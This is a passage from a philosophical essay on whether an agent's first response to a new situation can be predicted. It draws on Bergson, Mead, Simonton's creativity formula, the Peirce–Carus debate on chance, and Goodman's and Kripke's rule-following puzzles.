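Some forty years after *Time and Free Will*, in the essay "The Possible and the Real", Bergson turned his complaint about the fork into a general account of possibility. He thinks a thing first comes to exist, and people then imagine it back into the past and say that it was possible all along. In his view, people get this order wrong when they think of a possible thing as something less than a real one, like an outline yet to be filled in. Epoché Magazine's *Rebel Without a Cause* (2021) compares the possible to a mirror image, which needs something real to reflect. Crealectics' *Creation of the Possible (Bergson)* (2020) quotes Bergson's remark that an artist at work "is creating the possible as well as the real".

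In the essay, Bergson recalls that an interviewer asked him during the First World War how he pictured the great play of the future. He replied that if he knew what it was going to be, he would be writing it. It seemed to him that the interviewer imagined the play already lying in some cupboard of possibilities, to which a philosopher might have the key. Bergson grants that *Hamlet* was possible beforehand in the sense that nothing prevented it. He denies that the idea of *Hamlet* existed before Shakespeare wrote it, because anyone who had the complete idea, with every line in place, would already have created the play.

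This seems right about *Hamlet*, and the dispositional view can accept it. A glass can be fragile without containing a picture of its fragments. Similarly, Shakespeare could have had the disposition to write *Hamlet*, with everything that required (an ear for verse, years in the theatre, a stock of old plots), before the play existed in him or anywhere else. A regular theatregoer could still have predicted some of its general features, such as verse, murders and puns.

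The creative view requires that Shakespeare's abilities and circumstances left open what he would write. Bergson believed they did, but the absence of an outline doesn't prove it. A kaleidoscope's next pattern isn't stored anywhere in the tube, yet the position of the beads and the turn of the hand may completely determine it.

### The ballplayer's throw

The American philosopher George Herbert Mead approached novelty from social psychology. His best-known book, *Mind, Self, and Society*, was compiled after his death from students' notes and selections from unpublished manuscripts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Herbert Mead*. The book divides the self into a "me" and an "I". The "me" is the organised set of other people's attitudes that a person has taken on. For example, a ballplayer who has just fielded the ball knows what his teammates want and what will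 follow from each throw he could make. The "I" is his response to the play as he understands it, including those expectations.

Mead claims that the player doesn't know whether his throw will be brilliant or an error until he has made it, because the response enters his experience only as a memory. He can't observe himself acting, because by the time he looks, the act is over and has become part of the "me" that he will respond to next. Rehearsal only moves the difficulty to an earlier point. A tenant who has practised a speech to his landlord knows what he will say by the time he knocks on the door, but he didn't know it until he first said it to himself.

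Mead also uses an example from physics. As he tells it, scientists found that a gram of radium could keep a pot of water boiling with no apparent loss of energy, which made no sense if atoms were permanent. Somebody then suggested that the radium atom was breaking down. The facts needed an explanation but didn't contain this one, and Mead adds that it wasn't yet in the scientist's mind either.

The argument from memory shows only that an agent cannot observe its own response in advance. It doesn't show that the player's coach, who has watched him hurry his throws for three seasons, cannot predict another hurried throw. Yet Mead says several times that nobody else knows what the response will be. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets him as saying that the situation conditions the response without determining it, and that nobody can predict the specific act. But the situation,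 even if it includes the "me", is only part of what exists beforehand. The player also has an arm, reflexes and habits. Aboulafia (2016), in *George Herbert Mead and the Unity of the Self*, points out that Mead sometimes spoke of an unconscious self made up of bundles of habits, which he called character. A coach predicts the throw from such habits. Aboulafia also mentions doubts about how accurately the edited lectures present Mead's ideas, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on the words "nobody else knows".

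Mead had a separate reason for thinking that outsiders can't always predict responses. He held that some events are unpredictable in principle, including certain mutations and the creative responses of musicians, scientists and ballplayers. He thought that new things emerge in nature, as water did when hydrogen and oxygen first combined, since neither gas contained water. He says that people always find that a new thing follows from the past once it has appeared, but that "by definition" it does not follow from the past before then.

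The argument depends heavily on that definition, and the example supports the other side at least as well. Before hydrogen and oxygen first combined, both gases were already disposed to do so under the right conditions. The first water therefore showed dispositions that already existed, even if nobody could have worked out what water would be like. Mead also finds novelty almost everywhere. Even in walking, he says, each step turns out slightly different from what the walker expected. Such small differences don't contradict a forecast that says only that the walker will cross the road.

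Mead's account casts doubt on what people say about their own future behaviour. Someone who has never been in a burning building, and who explains how he would behave in one, may be reporting what others expect of a person in a fire. Mead calls these internalized expectations the "me". His wife may predict his actual response better than he does.

### Predicting the wheel

The radium example suggests a better reason why nobody else knows. Anyone who could have said beforehand which hypothesis the scientist would reach would have had the hypothesis first. Karl Popper used this idea against grand theories of history in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and nobody can scientifically predict today what people will know only tomorrow.

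Alasdair MacIntyre gave the argument its most memorable form in *After Virtue* (1981). Two people are talking in the Old Stone Age, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first explains, with some difficulty, about rims, spokes and a hub, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it. The reasoning is:

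1. To predict the invention of a concept in detail, a forecaster has to say what the concept is.
2. Anyone who can say what it is already has the concept.
3. If the forecaster has it, its invention no longer lies in the future.
4. So nobody can predict the first invention of a concept in detail.

This is the most secure of the arguments for unpredictability, since it requires no assumptions about free will, chance or the nature of time. But it applies only to the first time anyone has the concept. Once one person has it, that person can predict in detail how others will acquire it. Jean Piaget found that children of four or five usually think there is more water when somebody pours it from a wide glass into a tall thin one, and that a few years later most of them insist the amount is the same. The idea is new to each child, but any developmental psychologist can state it beforehand and say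 roughly when the child will acquire it. Most first responses are likewise new only to the agent. A guide dog that grasped which way an escalator was carrying people would surprise its trainers, but they already have the concept of direction.

The argument is also compatible with forecasts that don't specify what the invention will be. A Stone Age forecaster who had no idea of a wheel could still predict that people who dragged stones every summer would find some easier way to move them. This would predict the kind of invention, and adding "within my grandchildren's lifetime" would predict its timing too. Rates can also be predictable. In 1965 Gordon Moore, an American chemist who worked on semiconductors, forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling about once a year for the next ten years. He didn't have to know which inventions would make this possible.

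Even the content of something new can be predicted if existing concepts are enough to describe it. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev described an unknown metal that belonged below aluminium in his periodic table, and gave its approximate atomic weight and density. A French chemist discovered the metal, gallium, four years later. The wheel is different, because somebody who predicts "a round thing that turns under the load" has already done much of the inventing. Many cases fall between these two, since predictions can be more or less detailed.

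Popper and MacIntyre's argument also doesn't show that anyone creates a concept on the spot, in the sense that nothing beforehand fixed it. Even if the Stone Age had been deterministic and the inventor's habits had made the wheel inevitable, nobody could have predicted the wheel in detail without inventing it. The argument shows a limit on what forecasters can predict. This limit matters most when an agent forms a concept that nobody around it has, because observers can't even write down the forecast they would need.

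### Trying things without knowing what will work

In 1960 the American psychologist Donald Campbell offered a theory of how people reach such ideas. He reasoned that someone who already knows what will solve a problem learns nothing new by solving it. To go beyond what they could deduce from earlier knowledge, people must therefore make some attempts without knowing whether these will succeed. Campbell called these attempts blind variations. Most take place in thought, and the thinker keeps those that pass some test. *The structure of creative cognition in the human brain* quotes his conclusion that more trials, and more varied ones, give a greater chance of a productive innovation.

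The word "blind" caused decades of argument, partly because Campbell gave examples of blindness but no precise definition. He later tried the word "unjustified", but it never caught on. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, the theory's most prominent defender since the 1980s, admits in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (2022) that he added to the confusion. He wrongly equated blind variations with random ones and called the theory Darwinian, although Campbell had never required randomness and hadn't cited Darwin.

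Simonton now works with three numbers between 0 and 1. They describe an idea from the point of view of the person who has it:

- *p* is the initial probability of the idea. It is 1 if the idea comes to mind at once and 0 if it does not come at all in the first attempt at the problem.
- *u* is the usefulness of the idea, for example the proportion of the problem's requirements that it turns out to meet.
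- *v* is how much the person knew about that usefulness beforehand. Ignorance is 0, an educated guess is about 0.5, and full knowledge is 1.

The creativity of the idea, *c*, is then:

*c* = (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*)

The first factor measures originality and the last measures surprise. Simonton (2021), in *Scientific Creativity*, works through a case with *p* = 0.2, *u* = 0.8 and *v* = 0.5. These values could describe a woman who has lost the key to her garden shed and, after some time, thinks of taking the door off its hinges. She has a hunch that this will work, and it mostly does. Her idea scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.32. A locksmith might think of the hinges almost immediately and be nearly certain of the result, so that *p* is 0.9 and *v* is 0.95. For him, the same idea scores 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.004. Because the formula multiplies the factors, the score is zero if any of them is zero.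 A perpetual motion machine may be highly original, and its inventor may not know that it will fail, but its usefulness is 0 and so is its creativity.

Simonton measures how "sighted" an idea is by multiplying *p*, *u* and *v*. This gives 0.08 for the woman and about 0.68 for the locksmith. An idea is blind to the extent that its chance of coming up doesn't depend on how well it will work. *Evolution, creativity, intelligence, and madness* quotes Simonton's description of such probabilities as "decoupled from their utilities".

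So a blind attempt can have an ordinary cause, and some blind attempts can be much more likely than others. Suppose someone has forgotten the three-digit code of a bicycle lock and tries 000, 001, 002 and so on. Her trials are blind because the fact that 417 will open the lock doesn't make her try it any sooner. But an onlooker who sees her try 205 can predict that she will try 206 next. If she starts with family birthdays instead, she is far more likely to try some numbers than others, but her trials are still blind if the manufacturer picked the code at random. *From Something Old to Something New* defends Simonton along these lines against the philosopher Paul Thagard, who had used Galileo as an example. Simonton's theory doesn't imply that Galileo's discovery and some nonsensical thought were equally likely to succeed, and it includes a second stage that rejects the nonsense.

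A more serious objection is that creative people are often well guided. A good physicist doesn't try every combination of symbols. Simonton complains that critics who say this seldom define guidance. His own measure treats it as a matter of degree, so a physicist with a strong hunch is partly sighted. That answers the objection, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since any idea chosen with less than complete knowledge can count as partly blind. The formula also can't be used to identify the successful idea in advance, because nobody knows *u* until someone has tried the idea.

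The theory makes firmer predictions about rates. People who produce more ideas should also produce more good ones. For years Simonton defended a stricter rule, that the proportion of successes does not depend on how much a person produces. Several studies have challenged that rule, and he now thinks it was misleading to extend Campbell's theory from single thoughts to finished works.

In *Creative Thoughts as Acts of Free Will*, Simonton also connects blind variation with free will, pairing it with a theory in which chance first supplies the options and the person then chooses among them. But blind variation doesn't require chance, as the bicycle lock example shows.

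Campbell's theory supports the creative view less than it may seem to. Simonton's *p* is a probability that an idea has before it arrives. He also calls it "response strength", which is a tendency under another name. What the woman at the shed didn't know was whether taking off the door would work. A neighbour who had seen her dismantle a washing machine and two bicycles could have predicted that she would go for the hinges before she thought of them herself. (Psychologists who taught pigeons separate skills and then gave them a new problem were after forecasts of roughly this kind.)

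The hardest ideas to predict are those with no initial strength (*p* = 0), which come only after a break, often because of a chance event. Archimedes is supposed to have solved the problem of the king's gold crown when he got into his bath. To predict that, a forecaster would have needed to know about the bath as well as about Archimedes.

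## Does it matter whether the world is deterministic or chancy?

A determinist would say that the bath that helped Archimedes was as inevitable as everything else, and that calling it "chance" only means nobody saw it coming. The philosophers Charles Peirce and Paul Carus argued about this view in the 1890s in *The Monist*, an American quarterly that Carus edited. Peirce was a logician who had also worked for the United States Coast Survey for about thirty years, much of that time measuring gravity. His essay *The Doctrine of Necessity Examined* came out in April 1892, and he told Carus that he had never produced a stronger argument. Carus published two replies within six months. According to *An Open Debate on Indeterminism/Determinism*, an online exhibition about the exchange, Peirce's long rejoinder and another reply from Carus appeared together in July 1893.

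### Peirce's case for chance

Peirce agreed that nature is regular but denied that anyone had shown it to be exactly regular. His opponent, the "necessitarian", held that the laws of nature fix the exact values of quantities such as length and mass. Peirce asked how anyone could learn this from observation, since every measurement has some error. He thought the usual laboratory values for physical constants were about as accurate as an upholsterer's measurements of carpets and curtains. The more precise the measurements, the more surely they show small departures from the law. Physicists attributed these to errors of observation, and Peirce didn't dispute this.

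Science doesn't have to assume exactness before it starts, either. Peirce's reason, as Hauptli (2014) summarises it in teaching notes also titled *The Doctrine of Necessity Examined*, is that scientists claim only that their conclusions are probable and approximately true.

Peirce thinks we know too little about chance to treat a failure to find it as proof that there is none. He compares the search for chance to a chemist's search for traces of a substance in an ear of wheat. If she finds no indigo, she can conclude that there is none, because indigo is usually plentiful where it occurs. If she finds no iron, she should still suspect a trace, because iron is almost everywhere.

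All this shows that determinism is not an experimental result, but it gives no reason to think determinism false, since a perfectly lawful world would also produce scattered readings when measured with imperfect instruments. Peirce's positive argument against determinism is based on variety. The laws of mechanics are the same for every throw of the dice, so the laws alone can't explain why this throw came up sixes and the next did not. An imaginary opponent replies that the dice lay differently in the box and the hand moved differently, but those differences came from earlier ones, and so on back. In mechanics, six numbers describe each particle at any instant, three for position and three for velocity, and the count never changes. The determinist therefore has to say that all the variety in the world was there in some form from the beginning. Peirce finds it more believable that variety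 has been entering all along, because animals, languages, institutions and the fossil record all show growth and increasing complexity.

Peirce's inference from growing complexity to chance is weak. A pseudorandom number generator is deterministic, but someone who saw only its output might also think that new variety was entering all the time. Peirce himself admitted that growth might be mechanical.

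### Carus's replies

Carus agreed that no number of observations could prove strict necessity. He based his belief in it on formal knowledge, such as arithmetic and geometry, and on the conservation of matter and energy. On his account, cause and effect are the earlier and later states of a single process, in which the amounts of matter and energy stay the same and only the form changes. The new form can be one that never existed before. If someone glues two equal tetrahedra (pyramids with four triangular faces) together face to face, the resulting solid has six faces, and chance plays no part in the result. Carus thought hydrogen and oxygen form water in essentially the same way.

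Peirce answered that the six faces follow by subtraction, because two of the original eight disappear, whereas nobody could deduce the properties of water from definitions. That is true, but, as with Mead's use of the same example, it does not show that the gases could have done anything else. So Carus's main point survives: a response can be entirely new and still be inevitable. (Bergson, who rejected both determinism and chance, thought a response could be new without either.)

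Carus explained variety by saying that no two things are ever in the same place at the same time, so the same laws produce different results. He used "chance" for events that nobody intended or could calculate. In his example, a person holds two large silver coins, tails up, one just above the other, and drops the lower one about twenty inches. It turns over and lands heads. The upper one, dropped next, falls flat and shows tails. The result is no longer a matter of chance to someone who knows this.

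Carus extended this to people. A man is free, he wrote, when he acts from his own nature without compulsion, and anyone who knows his character and situation can predict his choice. If freedom were chance, Carus argued, a free man would behave more whimsically than a lunatic, and teachers would have a duty to make their pupils unfree. Carus was a determinist who also held something like the dispositional view. The two views are separable, because his predictions start from the man's character and would be nearly as good if that character only made the choice extremely likely.

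A disposition is also supposed to help bring about a response, whereas determinism by itself requires only that earlier and later states fit together. Peirce pointed out in his rejoinder that mechanics gives no reason to say that the past determines the future rather than the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about many physical theories: the complete state of the world today fixes what happened yesterday as firmly as what will happen tomorrow. But fixing an earlier event is different from producing it, since a dog's stop at an escalator doesn't produce its earlier training.

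### Chance that settles into habit

Peirce invoked chance mainly to allow for a tendency to form habits, and did not think it explained much on its own. He thought that when something happens by chance, it becomes slightly more likely to happen again, and that over a very long time this tendency produces regularities, including the laws of nature. Carus found this absurd, and compared it to expecting dice to acquire the habit of turning up the same faces if somebody shook them for long enough.

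Pólya's urn, a simple procedure that later mathematicians studied, shows that chance can produce order in roughly this way. An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. A player draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour. If the first draw is red, the chance of red on the second rises from one half to two thirds. By the time the urn holds a thousand balls, one more hardly changes the proportions, which settle at a value nobody could have predicted at the start. A newcomer who watched only the later draws would see red come up at a nearly constant rate.

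The urn example leaves Carus's better objection unanswered, because the urn works only if the player follows a fixed rule about adding balls, and Peirce likewise explains laws by a law of habit that he leaves unexplained. But the urn is useful as a picture of a creature rather than a universe. It shows how a creature's first response could be largely due to chance, while later ones become easy to predict because of how the first few happened to go.

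Peirce said that a habit amounts to a "would-be". Legg and Misak, in *Charles Sanders Peirce on Necessity*, describe how he changed his mind about would-bes. In 1878 he imagined a diamond that forms inside a cushion of soft cotton and burns up before anything has touched it. He concluded that there was no fact about whether the diamond had been hard, because no one had tried to scratch it. He later called this a grievous error, because it reduced what *would* happen to what *will* happen. On his later view, the diamond was hard because it would have resisted a scratch.

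In 1910 Peirce applied the idea to a die. To say that a die has a one-in-three chance of showing a three or a six is to say that it has a certain "would-be", which he compared to a man's habit. Describing the habit means saying how the man would behave and on what occasions, but the habit does not consist of those actions. Similarly, if someone threw a new die six times, saw no threes or sixes, and then lost it, the die would still have had a would-be of one third throughout. A longer list of throws would be better evidence of the would-be, but no list could be the would-be itself, because it leaves out all the throws that nobody made. Peirce could therefore say that an agent already had a tendency to respond to something it had never met, without claiming that the response was certain.

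It is less clear what such a tendency belongs to. In *Are objective chances compatible with determinism?*, Bradley (2017) reports that Peirce attached chances to the object, whereas Karl Popper attached them to the whole arrangement, including how and where the object is thrown. A coin biased towards heads would probably land heads less often on the Moon, where weaker gravity gives the bias less effect. Bradley doubts that the two ways of talking reflect a real disagreement about what exists. But Popper's is safer for a forecaster, because a dog's chance of stopping could differ between a street and a department store even if the dog hadn't changed.

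### Determinism without foresight

If Carus was right about necessity, this would help forecasters less than he supposed. Starting from a number between 0 and 1, one can repeatedly double it and drop the whole part whenever the result reaches 1 or more. The rule leaves nothing to chance. Here are the first eight steps from two starting numbers that differ by a thousandth:

| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
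|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.800 |
| 0.301 | 0.602 | 0.204 | 0.408 | 0.816 | 0.632 | 0.264 | 0.528 | 0.056 |

The error doubles at each step, so a forecaster who measures the starting number a thousand times more accurately can predict only about ten more steps. The billiard table with the convex obstacle magnifies small differences in the same way. This is sensitive dependence on initial conditions, the main feature of what mathematicians call chaos.

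A marble in a mixing bowl is just as deterministic, but it ends up at the bottom from almost any starting point. Some of an animal's responses may be like the marble and others like the doubled number. A trained dog stops at a kerb despite rain, noise and a hurried handler, but which side it uses to block the handler's way may depend on where its feet are. A trainer could know that determinism is true and still not know which kind of response she was dealing with.

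A forecast can also fail because the agent hears it, as happens with Ismael's box of lights or a contrary person.

With a large group, though, even a public forecast can come true. In an invented town, some of a restaurant's regulars stay away when they expect a crowd. If the local paper predicts that a share *p* of the regulars will come on Friday, the share that actually comes is 0.9 − 0.5*p*. A forecast of 0.8 brings in 0.5, and a forecast of 0.4 brings in 0.7, but a forecast of 0.6 brings in 0.6. The economist Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that such a self-fulfilling forecast exists whenever the response changes smoothly with what people are told. Ismael's box has no such middle value, because it has to flash either red or green.

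### A chance of 0.8

A one-in-a-thousand chance that a guide dog will miss a kerb barely reduces the accuracy of a forecast, but larger chances reduce it more. If a dog at its first escalator has an objective chance of 0.8 of stopping at the plate, the best simple forecast is that it will stop, which has an 80 per cent chance of being right. A forecaster who instead says "stop" at random 80 per cent of the time and "go" the other 20 per cent can expect to be right only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of the time.

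She could instead give a probability, *f*. A common way of scoring this is to count a stop as 1 and a failure to stop as 0, and to square the difference between *f* and the outcome. Her expected error is then:

0.8(1 − *f*)² + 0.2*f*² = 0.16 + (*f* − 0.8)²

The last term is zero when *f* is 0.8, so her expected error is 0.16. It rises to 0.20 if she says 1 because she is sure the dog will stop, and to 0.25 if she says 0.5. Nothing she could learn before the dog reaches the plate would bring her expected error below 0.16.

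She can predict much better how many of a hundred such dogs will stop, if they respond independently. She can expect about 80 to stop, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4. The number will be between 72 and 88 more than nineteen times in twenty. Similarly, Peirce wrote in 1892 that if 80 per cent of the grains in a cargo are of a certain quality, then nine out of ten handfuls of a thousand grains will contain between 780 and 820 such grains.

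These figures also answer one of Carus's arguments. He thought that any tiny departures from law in the smallest parts of nature would add up and become visible in larger bodies. The standard deviation does grow, from 0.4 for one dog to 4 for a hundred and 40 for ten thousand. But as a share of the total number of dogs, it falls from 40 per cent to 4 per cent and then to 0.4 per cent. A large body could therefore look almost perfectly lawful even if its parts were not.

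This holds only if the dogs' responses are independent. If a single event, such as a loud announcement, had a 20 per cent chance of making all hundred dogs walk on, the average number stopping would still be 80, but the standard deviation would be 40, because either every dog would stop or none would. Peirce similarly required that the cargo of grain be stirred thoroughly before handfuls were taken, and that the investigator choose which quality to count before looking at the sample.

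The same count could arise without any objective chance. Perhaps 80 of the dogs always stop and the other 20 never do. A forecaster who could tell them apart could be right every time. Testing each dog repeatedly would help to reveal this, because each would keep doing what it did before. Repeated tests would not reveal a hidden cause that changed from one occasion to the next, such as the exact position of the dog's feet. The random draws that vary a language model's answers are also hidden causes of this kind, since a seeded generator usually produces them. The difference between chance and ignorance matters to a forecaster mainly because it affects whether further study could improve her forecasts, and she can often find that out only by studying further.

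### Between possibility and necessity

A chance of 0.8 measures how strong a tendency is but doesn't explain what kind of connection it is. In *Getting Causes from Powers* (2011), Stephen Mumford and Rani Lill Anjum propose that a tendency is more than a possibility and less than a necessity, and can't be explained by either.

Mumford and Anjum's reasoning applies even to striking a match. The match might light or snap, but striking it is directed towards lighting in a way that it isn't directed towards snapping, so lighting is more than merely possible. If striking the match made the flame necessary, it would light whatever else was added, just as a square has four sides whatever its colour. But adding a gust of wind can prevent the flame, so they conclude that striking never makes it necessary, even when the match lights.

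A defender of necessity can object that striking the match was only part of the cause. The whole cause included dry wood, oxygen and still air. A gust removes the still air, so adding one doesn't test the whole cause. Mumford and Anjum reply that the absence of a gust is not a power and can't do anything. But determinism doesn't require absences to do anything. It concerns the complete state of the world, and adding a gust would change that state.

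The objection successfully defends determinism, but Mumford and Anjum are right about the causes that people usually know. A trainer knows the dog's schooling and temperament, and perhaps the layout of the store. None of these guarantees that the dog will stop, and she can't list everything that might interfere. Whether or not determinism is true, she relies on a connection that holds unless something interferes.

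### Replaying a choice

Many people who accept that chance plays a part in how dogs and matches behave find it harder to accept in a free choice. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen believes that people have free will and that free will is incompatible with determinism. In "Free Will Remains a Mystery" (2000), he explains why he can't see how it is compatible with indeterminism either. He imagines that Alice has to choose between telling the truth and lying, and that she tells the truth, though nothing beforehand determined that she would. God then returns the universe a thousand times to exactly the state it was in a minute before her choice, and each time lets events go forward again.

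If Alice's undetermined choice were replayed many times, she would sometimes tell the truth and sometimes lie. Van Inwagen argues that the proportion of truths would almost certainly settle at some value, such as 0.7. Someone who had watched 726 replays could not help thinking that the result of the 727th would be a matter of chance. Alice's original choice was no different from the replays, so it looks like chance too, and it is hard to see how it was up to her.

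Indeterminism alone does not guarantee that the proportion of replays in which Alice tells the truth will settle. She could tell the truth once, lie twice, tell the truth four times, lie eight times, and so on, and the proportion would swing between about two thirds and one third forever. Van Inwagen must assume that Alice has the same chance of telling the truth in every replay, independently of the others. This is natural if every replay starts from the same state, but someone who thinks that free choices have no definite chances will reject it.

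Alice would still matter even if the proportion were stable. If she told the truth in 990 replays out of a thousand and a habitual liar did so in 100, the difference would presumably come from their characters. Peirce could call each proportion a would-be. But their characters would not explain why a particular replay went one way and not the other, so van Inwagen's worry about that remains.

If van Inwagen is right, even a free choice has odds, and a forecaster who knew that Alice's were 0.7 could forecast her choice just as the trainer forecasts the dog's. But the odds are hard to learn, because nobody can replay a choice. Asking Alice the same question on a thousand evenings would not be a replay, because she would remember her earlier answers.

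### Free acts with no known odds

*Can Self-Determined Actions Be Predictable?* (Pundik, 2019) examines Robert Lockie's theory that free agents, rather than natural law or chance, determine their own actions. Pundik argues that on this theory a free act may have a probability, but nobody can know it, so a forecast can be based only on the agent's earlier free acts.

Pundik first argues that a justified prediction requires a causal generalisation. The number of people who drowned by falling into swimming pools once rose and fell with the number of films in which Nicolas Cage appeared, but nobody should use next year's films to predict drownings. He then looks for something in Lockie's theory that could serve as the cause in such a generalisation.

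A person's moral nature cannot determine a choice, because Lockie says that persons determine choices and their parts do not. A person's reasons cannot determine it either, since Lockie thinks that the person weighs them and then decides. Lockie also argues that an objective chance existing separately from the person would interfere with the person's control. Only the whole person is left to determine the choice. But each person is unique on Lockie's theory, and no law makes one free agent act like another, so observing other people doesn't help predict what this person will choose.

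Pundik tests this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of somebody who could not bring himself to torture an innocent person for ten dollars. Lockie wants to say that such a refusal is free. Pundik observes that he can walk into a class of about 150 students he has never met and predict that they would all refuse. Since Pundik knows nothing about their earlier actions, Lockie can't explain how the refusals could be both free and predictable. Pundik himself thinks that such a refusal is not free if the person's nature determines it.

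Pundik counts the unpredictability of free acts as an advantage, because it would explain why common-law courts are hostile to predictive evidence when they decide whether somebody is guilty. But a forecaster could no longer use what similar people had done, or what she knew of the agent's character and reasons. If the situation was new to the agent, she would have only the agent's free acts in other kinds of situation. She might not be able to use even those, because Pundik's rule requires something causal to connect one free act with the next, and he has already ruled out the most likely candidates.

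Stable rates of behaviour are a further difficulty for Pundik. Suppose a shopkeeper gives new customers too much change by mistake, and year after year about four in five of them hand it back. As Bradley says, observed frequencies are evidence of chances, so the shopkeeper would have good evidence of the odds for new customers on average, though not for any particular one. Pundik could reply that the honest customers were not acting freely. But if he said this about every act that turned out to be predictable, forecasters would lose very little, because the only acts they couldn't predict would be the ones he called free.

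## What does a record of past behaviour settle about a new case?

The shopkeeper can learn from last year's new customers because next year's will be in much the same position. Someone predicting a first response has to reason from the recorded situations to a different kind of situation. An imaginary sealed box with a lever and a pointer illustrates the problem. Somebody has pushed the lever to notches 1, 2 and 3, and the pointer has moved to the matching number each time, but nobody has tried notch 4.

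The obvious rule is that the pointer matches the lever, so that *y* = *x*. But another rule fits the record just as well:

*y* = *x* + (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3)

At notches 1, 2 and 3, one of the brackets is zero, so the product is zero. At notch 4 the product is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, so the rule predicts 10 where the first rule predicts 4. Halving the product gives a rule that also fits the record but predicts 7. With the right multiple of the product, a rule can fit the record and predict any value at notch 4.

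Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities when evidence comes in, shows how the record affects the choice between the first two rules:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability of the record under the first rule ÷ probability of the record under the second)

Suppose a forecaster considers only these two rules and starts out thinking *y* = *x* is nine times as likely as its rival. Both rules made the record certain, so the fraction is 1 ÷ 1 and her odds stay at 9 to 1. She gives 4 a probability of 0.9 and 10 a probability of 0.1, as she would have without the record. Someone who started at 1 to 9 would reverse those probabilities on the same evidence. Another thousand pushes to the same three notches would not bring the two forecasts closer together.

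The record rules out a great deal. If the pointer moved at random to a whole number from 1 to 10, the chance of this record would have been one in a thousand. A forecaster who began with even odds between random movement and *y* = *x* should now favour *y* = *x* by 1,000 to 1. So a record can separate rules that give different results for the cases in it. Testing notch 4 would separate *y* = *x* from its rival, but if the pointer moved to 4, one could add a fourth bracket, (*x* − 4), to the rival and get a rule that fits all four results and gives 29 at notch 5.

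### Green and grue

Most people would start with odds far better than 9 to 1 on *y* = *x*, because the other rule looks contrived. The philosopher Nelson Goodman wanted to know which patterns in past cases people may project onto new ones, and he showed how hard it is to say what makes a rule contrived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) gives two inferences that have the same form. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but finding that one man in a room is a third son does not support the claim that all the men in the room are.

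Goodman made the problem harder with an invented word, "grue". With 2031 as the cutoff date, a thing is grue if it is green and examined before then, or blue and not examined before then. (No emerald has to change colour to be grue.) Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue, so the same observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. For an emerald first examined in 2031, the first claim predicts green and the second predicts blue.

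The natural objection to "grue", that it has a date hidden in it, depends on which language one starts with. Suppose some people grow up with "grue" and its partner "bleen", which applies to things examined before 2031 if they are blue, and to all other things if they are green. They would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2031, and otherwise bleen", so to them "green" is the word with a date in it. Because the two languages mirror each other exactly, no test of grammar or definition can separate the good words from the bad. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks, 2006) includes another objection in a list of possible faults, that "grue" picks out an unnatural property. Most people probably feel this, but somebody then has to say which properties are natural and how anyone finds out.

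Goodman's own answer was that people have made many predictions with "green" and hardly any with "grue". He called this entrenchment. When two hypotheses have done equally well so far, he favoured the one with the better entrenched words. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, is surprised that philosophers have paid so little attention to this solution. One reason may be that it describes how people choose without explaining why their choices should turn out well, although Goodman thought it a mistake to ask for that explanation.

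Entrenchment is also little help in predicting a creature that doesn't share our words. The guide dog's file records that it stops at stairs and kerbs. The dog may have learned to stop wherever the level changes under its paws, or wherever it sees an edge running across its path. None of these rules is as contrived as "grue", and all of them may fit every entry in the file. But the metal plate of an escalator is level with the floor, so a dog that goes only by changes of level would walk onto it.

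### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke went further in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), which he presented as "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*). Suppose that a woman who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57 is asked for 68 + 57, and she says 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she had always meant a different function, quus, which gives the same result as addition for numbers below 57, and 5 otherwise (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Rule-Following and Intentionality*). All her past sums fit both functions. If she had meant quus, she should have answered 5 to be consistent with her earlier use of the word. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, points out that the problem applies to every expression in a language.

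Goodman asked which prediction the evidence supports. Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about the woman made it true that she meant plus, and lets her cite anything in her past behaviour or her mind.

Defenders of dispositions can say that she meant plus because she was disposed to give the sum, even for pairs of numbers that nobody had yet put to her. Kripke replies that her dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give their sum. All her dispositions therefore fit both plus and a function that differs from plus only for those numbers. Like the record, they don't settle which of the two rules she meant.

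Kripke also objects that people are disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry will say that 68 + 57 is 115. We would normally say that he means plus and gets it wrong, but if his dispositions fixed what he meant, 115 would be the right answer for him.

The dispositionalist can idealise and say that the woman *would* give the sum of any two numbers if she had unlimited memory, attention and time. Kripke answers that nobody knows what she would say with a brain enlarged that much, and she might go mad. If the dispositionalist adds that she would still carry out her intention to add, he has assumed what he set out to explain. Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher, replied to the first point that physicists say how a gas would behave if its molecules took up no room, without knowing what else would be true in such a world. That seems a fair defence of idealising in general,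 but it leaves Kripke's second point unanswered, because the dispositionalist still has to describe the ideal adder without mentioning addition.

In what he called a sceptical solution, Kripke gives up the search for a fact about the woman alone. On this view, other people count her as meaning plus as long as her answers agree with theirs often enough.

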